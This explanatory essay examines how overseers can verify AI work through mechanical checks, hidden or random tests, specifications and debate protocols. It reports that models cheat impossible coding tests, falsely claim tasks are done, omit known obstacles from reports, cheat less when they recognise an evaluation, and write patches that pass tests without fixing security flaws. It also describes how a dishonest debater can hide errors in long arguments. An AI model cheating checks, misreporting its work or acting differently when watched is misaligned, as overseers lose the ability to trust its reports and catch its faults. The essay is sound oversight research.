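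They expect two other problems to make this worse. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents also produce research much faster, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. In most fields, later work would eventually expose the errors. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judgements that an AI system is safe, where a mistake might surface only after somebody has deployed a dangerous system.

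This argument gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't show how large it is. It also applies to mechanical checks, though an overseer can plant faults at any time to measure how many a mechanical check misses. But the planted faults would have to resemble the ones the producer now makes, which nobody has noticed.

### How often models cheat tests or misreport their work

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Some of these tests use coding tasks that no honest solution can complete. The rates of cheating and false claims on these tasks are weak evidence about ordinary work, but they are easy to interpret because any apparent success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's card, which reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's card, which reports that GPT-5.5 falsely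 said it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

Telling a model not to cheat often reduces cheating. According to Anthropic's card, the instruction reduced Opus 4.7's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate on impossible coding tasks fell from 37.5% to 20%. But the instruction can also fail. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, the older Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% of attempts without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

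Newer models from some companies cheat much less. In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates from repeated runs of 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 was 4.1% (何, 2026, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*).

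The rates depend heavily on the test. On a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a sentence that told the model it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

peralice calls these results very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single environment. Still, if a model cheats less when it knows that somebody is testing it, a low rate in a recognisable test may be too optimistic about its behaviour at work. Optimisation pressure could even produce this pattern, since training against recognisable tests rewards good behaviour only where the model recognises one.

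A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists among its main findings that this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this finding and another, that the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. For an overseer, a report that omits a known problem can do as much harm as a cheated test, because both make unfinished work look finished.

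### Patches that pass without fixing the cause

An output can pass a test without fixing the problem, even when there was no attempt to cheat. Suppose an online shop's server crashes whenever it receives an order with no items, and the test submits one through the website. A patch that makes the website refuse empty orders passes the test, but the server still crashes when the phone app sends one.

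The main evidence that models write such patches comes from the security vendor 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws that developers had disclosed between March and May 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program does. The success rate was low. Models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Some patches also subtly changed the program's behaviour.

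The study probably overstates how often this happens in general. The researchers chose flaws with complicated official fixes, and in some runs they deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The two models also graded the patches, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. A company that sells security products may also benefit from the conclusion that automated repair needs skilled engineers.

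A second vendor, Endor Labs, reports similar results on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*). Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 59.8% by the functional measure and 19.0% by the security measure, so at least 40% of its patches met the functional standard but not the security one. An overseer who ran only the functional tests would have accepted all of those patches.

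### Defences and their limits

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result. In the example where all the faults become hidden, suppose a second, independent check still catches 70% of them, with a 2% false alarm rate. Among outputs that pass the first check, the share that also pass the second falls from 93% to 85%, while the pass rate on the first check rises from 84% to 96%. The overseer can tell from this divergence that something is wrong.

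The warning is weaker if faults that pass the first check also tend to pass the second, hidden one. It also weakens with use, because a developer who keeps retraining until the model does well on the hidden check, or who picks the best of many models by their scores on it, is selecting for outputs that pass. This creates the optimisation pressure that hiding the check was meant to avoid, even if the model never sees it.

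Choosing checks at random makes it harder to tailor an output to particular ones. Suppose an overseer has 20 checks but can run only five on each output. If the five are known in advance, the output only has to satisfy those. If the overseer draws them after receiving the output, a fault that breaks four of the 20 has a 72% chance of being caught, and a fault that breaks only one has a 25% chance. Running all 20 would catch both, so random choice is mainly useful when that would take too much time or compute. It also offers less protection over long training, because repeated draws eventually expose the producer to the whole pool.

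However an overseer selects checks from a list, they will miss a fault that passes every check on it. Freivalds' test of a matrix product is stronger than most checks because every wrong product fails for at least half of the possible random columns. With a list of 20 hand-written checks, an overseer has no guarantee that a wrong output will fail any of them.

Checks written independently are less likely to share blind spots. Mierczuk and colleagues had both models grade every patch, partly because each model graded its own work differently from the other's. Planting faults helps measure how independent two checks are. If each misses 30 of 100 planted faults, independent checks would miss about nine of the same ones. If they miss 25 of the same ones, the second check adds little. But authors who work from the same written requirements can all overlook the same omission, and this test will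 not reveal it if the people planting the faults overlooked it too.

A complete specification removes the problem, because an output passes exactly when it is correct. The catch rate *c* is then 100%, so the formula gives zero faulty outputs among those accepted, whatever their initial share and however strongly training favours passing. Sorting has such a specification, so a developer can reward a model for passing the check without training it to produce faults that the check misses.

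This holds only if the checker has no exploitable bugs and the specification includes everything the overseer wants. Optimisation pressure tests both conditions harder than ordinary use does. People may leave a requirement unwritten because no human programmer would think of breaking it. The check's catch rate is then zero for outputs that break that requirement, and training that rewards passing does nothing to discourage them.

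## How far checks reach when people cannot judge the work

A mechanical check doesn't require anyone to understand the work it tests, so an overseer could in principle use one on work that no person can follow. The argument that this will keep working as AI systems overtake their overseers has four premises:

1. The AI system can put its work into a form that a machine can check.
2. Every error that matters breaks some invariant.
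3. The overseer can state that invariant without being able to judge the work.
4. The check still catches errors after training or selection has favoured outputs that pass it.

All four hold, or nearly hold, for the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents wrote. A mathematician can write the one-line theorem even though they could never read the proof's 13 million lines. However strongly the agents are optimised to pass the check, the kernel will not accept a false theorem unless it has a bug.

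Most other work loses something when people put it into checkable form. A company can express a merger plan's budget in numbers, but not its reasons for expecting the two workforces to get along. Invariants catch every important error only if they cover enough of the work, and an answer can satisfy a list of separate conditions and still be wrong.

Overseers can often state useful invariants without expertise. A weak chess player can say that swapping the two sides shouldn't change a position's rating. But invariants that are easier to state without expertise tend to rule out fewer errors, and the conditions that would catch the rest usually require knowledge of the subject. A layperson might not think to exclude zero when stating Fermat's Last Theorem, and could not check the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

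Optimisation pressure makes this trade-off more serious, because training against a partial list of conditions can leave mainly the faults that the list misses.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without evidence.

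| Task | Kind | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Crisp | Every step |
| Writing code for an experiment | Crisp | Tests and properties that someone has stated |
| Finding a bus in a photograph | Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Whether the answer stays the same when the picture is mirrored |
| Saying what an experiment implies about a model's safety | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Whether the numbers match the data |
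| Judging from many studies whether a model is safe | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Whether the stated probabilities fit together |

Tasks that seem clear-cut often involve judgement calls. An AI agent that searches another model for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, which situations to test and how to interpret the results. An automated check can confirm that the code ran and that the totals are right, but not that the agent made these decisions well.

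In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks which parts of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend) would be easiest to evaluate if AI systems did the work. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether some measure improved. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, people have a good record of judging whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, has no experiments or formal proofs to rely on, so people can only think about it, and their record of evaluating it is much weaker.

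Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. AI systems could then do a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research. He also points out that people rarely judge an output entirely on its own, because they also consider the process that produced it. For instance, they can study how an AI system behaves on tasks with strong checks and predict how it will behave on others.

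Bowkis and colleagues argue that such predictions can't be checked when nobody can evaluate the results of a task, because nobody can measure whether good performance on easier tasks carried over to it. They suggest studying the problem on tasks that experts can judge but laypeople can't. Researchers could give laypeople various kinds of help and compare their verdicts with the experts'.

### Code that passes its tests

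Researchers can already compare mechanical checks with expert judgement in programming, because many projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that still needed changes before anyone could use it. METR looked for incorrect functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and other problems with code quality.

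METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) later reported a larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that a correct solution should pass. Four maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five models to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each solution. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

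METR adjusted these figures for the maintainers' inconsistency. It also showed them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted received 50%. Without this adjustment, the average difference was 35 points.

Some of the rejected solutions only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the problem. The maintainers had to work without the formatting checks and tests they normally run, which could have caught some of these faults. But an overseer without a maintainer's knowledge would have seen only that all these solutions passed.

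METR doesn't conclude that models can't meet the maintainers' standard, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard. When it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error.

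*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's study, questions whether acceptance rates were rising at all. It also reports that the models passed the tests half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, but met the maintainers' standard at that success rate only on tasks that take 8 minutes.

A November 2026 benchmark called SWE-CoWork tests newer models in a simulated software company, where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change fixes a problem, but fully completed less than 8% of the 101 assignments. The gap is smaller than it looks, because if each assignment had five independent tests, a model that passed 63% of tests would pass all five only about 10% of the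 time.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects may be too strict, because programmers write them to confirm one particular change and not to accept every correct solution. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

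### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

For work that people can't judge, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who won. The human doesn't have to read everything. For example, one debater might submit a large program, and the other might claim that a certain function gives a wrong result. The debaters then narrow the dispute to one line, and finally to which version of a library the company uses, which the human can look up.

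Debate depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people in both roles. They found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right. The whole argument then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being right. The honest debater can say the argument is probably wrong, but must admit that any particular step is almost certainly right. If there is exactly one error, a judge who examines a random step has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost the same to the judge, because its author also says each step is very likely right and the opponent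 also insists there must be an error somewhere.

Such arguments are easy to construct. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would support the wrong answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. After ten independent claims, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The debater then has several false claims to build on without knowing which ones are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

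Barnes and Christiano use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that the number has no factors below some value *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater may know that the number isn't prime but not which of the two claims is false. Knowing that would help to find a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only if factoring large enough numbers is infeasible.

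A global invariant can settle this dispute without locating the error. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some non-prime numbers, such as 341, also pass this test, but stronger tests exist. The dishonest debater could reply that the theorem behind the test might contain an error too, but a formal proof would answer this.

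Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime-number example to cause trouble in practice. They worry about questions like those from physics, where they could find no comparable test and no feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments. In their view, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. The PCP theorem gives this kind of robustness to formal proofs, but not to arguments in ordinary language.

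### Debates over a complete record

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by having one debater write out the complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads it and points to one step it claims is wrong. The person checks only that step. If the step is wrong, the opponent wins. Otherwise, the first debater wins.

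This protocol needs the same number of human judgements however long the reasoning is. For reasoning of *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* computing steps, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the human and the honest debater. The guarantee also covers human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised their main theorem for that case in Lean.

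The debate protocol works only if the reasoning breaks down into steps that people can judge correctly, the debaters can predict those judgements, and the author can write out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal contracts as an application, because a single misplaced comma can cost millions and checking one takes experts a long time. Their protocol would show the human only a few sentences, but the opposing AI would have to check the whole contract.

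A complete record can turn a global error into a local one. In the report whose three price comparisons form a cycle, the opponent can't point to any one claim that is certainly false. But if the author also has to supply one price for each product, any prices the author picks will contradict at least one of the three claims. The opponent can find that claim, and the human only has to compare two numbers.

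The record may be too long to write, however. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later discussion of the protocol, considers an AI system that takes shortcuts it learned in training. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full record has a million steps. Writing only the 1,000 short steps and expanding the one the opponent challenges would take 2,000 steps in all. But this brings back the obfuscated argument, because the author can include steps whose truth neither debater knows, and the opponent may be sure that one of them is false without knowing which to challenge.

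### Debates over probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the second debater, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then says that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities imply that its estimate for the previous claim was wrong in the direction the prover predicted. A human judges the claim in the last round.

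Suppose the prover claims that a number has no factors, and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator knows from a test that the number isn't prime, but not which range contains the factor. It therefore assigns a probability of 0% to the main claim and 99% to each claim that a range is empty. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one of the 100 claims is false and each is equally likely to be false. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so on average it gains nothing by guessing.

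Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average reward low, even if the prover hides its errors well. They also prove that an honest prover can reliably earn a higher reward if it knows the answers to all its smaller claims and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in its smaller claims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Let ε be the largest chance that any smaller claim has the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρε, however the errors are connected. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is what the majority found. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

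An argument whose 100 steps must all be right is far less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is wrong only 1% of the time but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is about a thousand debates. Repeatedly halving a long chain of steps doesn't avoid the problem, because each division has a ρ of 2, and the seven rounds needed for 128 steps give 2⁷ = 128.

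The theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The paper's last three authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) summarizes the first version. In a discussion of it, Beth Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original work with Christiano. The new definition still puts long chains at a disadvantage. Irving agreed that researchers need to find out how often stable arguments exist in practice. He told another reader that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from it. He also called systematic errors in human judgement a big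 issue.

Neither protocol gives an overseer a new invariant for testing a finished report. The version with a complete record relies on an opponent who can find the error, and then a person checks one step. The version with probabilities includes a global consistency check, much like those for forecasts, but the check tests the estimator's probabilities, not the prover's report. That version's guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so the judge can still be wrong on any one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

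### Combining evidence about safety

Before releasing a model, a developer has to reach one judgement from many studies. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, and are mainly concerned with estimates of the probability that a new model isn't scheming. Such an estimate can be badly wrong even if every study is correct and states its own uncertainty correctly, because the result depends on how the uncertainties are connected. With 100 claims that each have a 99% chance of being right, the possibilities include:

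| How the errors are connected | Chance that all 100 claims are right |
|---|---|
| The claims are all right or all wrong together | 99% |
| Each claim is right or wrong independently | 37% |
| Exactly one claim is always wrong | 0% |

A reviewer who checks the claims one at a time sees the same 99% in all three cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate don't solve this problem, because most treat a conclusion as following from its parts by simple logic. People would still have to make difficult judgements about the parts, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

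The corrected version of prover-estimator debate, published two months after their paper, partly answers this. Its estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false answers, so it can represent how the claims within a step are connected. But ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and in theory the computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim. The protocol still needs a fixed rule for which combinations make the conclusion true, and no such rule exists for deciding that a model is safe.

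Some invariants could apply to a safety assessment. If ten studies each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right must lie between 0% and 90%, and the chance that at least one is right must lie between 90% and 100%. A machine can reject any estimate outside these limits, but they are too wide to rule out much. Such checks would be more useful if the assessment had to list the assumptions behind each study. Suppose it lists an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false and would make all ten studies wrong if it were. The chance that all ten are wrong must then be at least 10%, so a machine could reject an estimate of one in ten billion.

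With such a list, a machine could also search for circular support. For example, researchers might trust a test of honesty because it agrees with a probe of the model's activations, and trust the probe because it agrees with the test. The machine could also find experiments that the assessment counts twice because they appear in two papers. An overseer could add one more failed safety test to the evidence and ask for the assessment again, much as Fluri and colleagues added crimes to a suspect's record. If the new assessment rates the model as safer, the reasoning probably contains a mistake.

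These checks don't require the overseer to judge the research itself, but they can't find a shared assumption that nobody has listed. Bowkis and colleagues mention using Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertainties depend on one another, to make more of the connections explicit. They also suggest having an AI agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much information the new studies preserve. People could then review a few studies closely, with fewer connections to consider. If the first agent only selected the most important existing papers, the overseer would have to trust its selection.

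### What overseers should rely on

Some researchers expect formal specifications to handle much of the checking when people cannot judge the work. Lorica (2026) discusses this prospect with de Moura, Lean's creator, in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, covering single programs, whole systems of verified software, and security rules for AI agents. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme, has a similar aim for AI systems that act in the physical world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the model is accurate.

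This approach works best when the overseer can limit what a system does without judging the quality of its work. For example, a bank manager who can't read an agent's code can still require that the agent never transfer more than €10,000 without approval. The approach is weaker when safety depends on facts missing from the model of the world. The repair crew's model left out only the warm-up fuel, but a model of a hospital or a city would leave out far more.

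Others treat mechanical checks as one source of evidence among several. Carlsmith expects evaluations of AI research to combine checks on outputs with evidence about the systems that produced them, and METR recommends using benchmarks as one piece of evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats debate as only part of a larger argument, which also needs good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. An overseer who can't judge the work can still act on a failed check, but must rely on this other evidence when a check passes.

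In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth doubts that people can hand over work they couldn't do themselves. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects most attempts to outsource alignment research to fail in a similar way, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell an expert from a confident fraud. The client may not notice that the work has failed, and then can't improve it by trying again.

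A reviewer of the essay replied that it is usually easier to recognise a good idea than to invent one. If this were mostly false, even a correct solution to alignment would fail to convince the people who had to use it. Outsourcing might therefore work if people moved slowly, thought hard about each proposal and had strong protection against deception. The reviewer also warned that a reckless company might follow its own AI system's overconfident advice. Wentworth proposes that clients learn more about the problem themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

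The request for seven perpendicular lines is globally inconsistent. Two lines on a sheet of paper can be perpendicular, but three can't all be perpendicular to one another, because if A and C are both perpendicular to B, they are parallel. A solver could prove that the request is impossible, so the client wouldn't have to trust the expert's word. But someone has to specify that the lines must lie on a flat sheet, which the client might think too obvious to mention. Without that condition, an AI system could pass the check by returning seven lines in seven-dimensional space, where they can all be perpendicular to one another but nobody can draw them.
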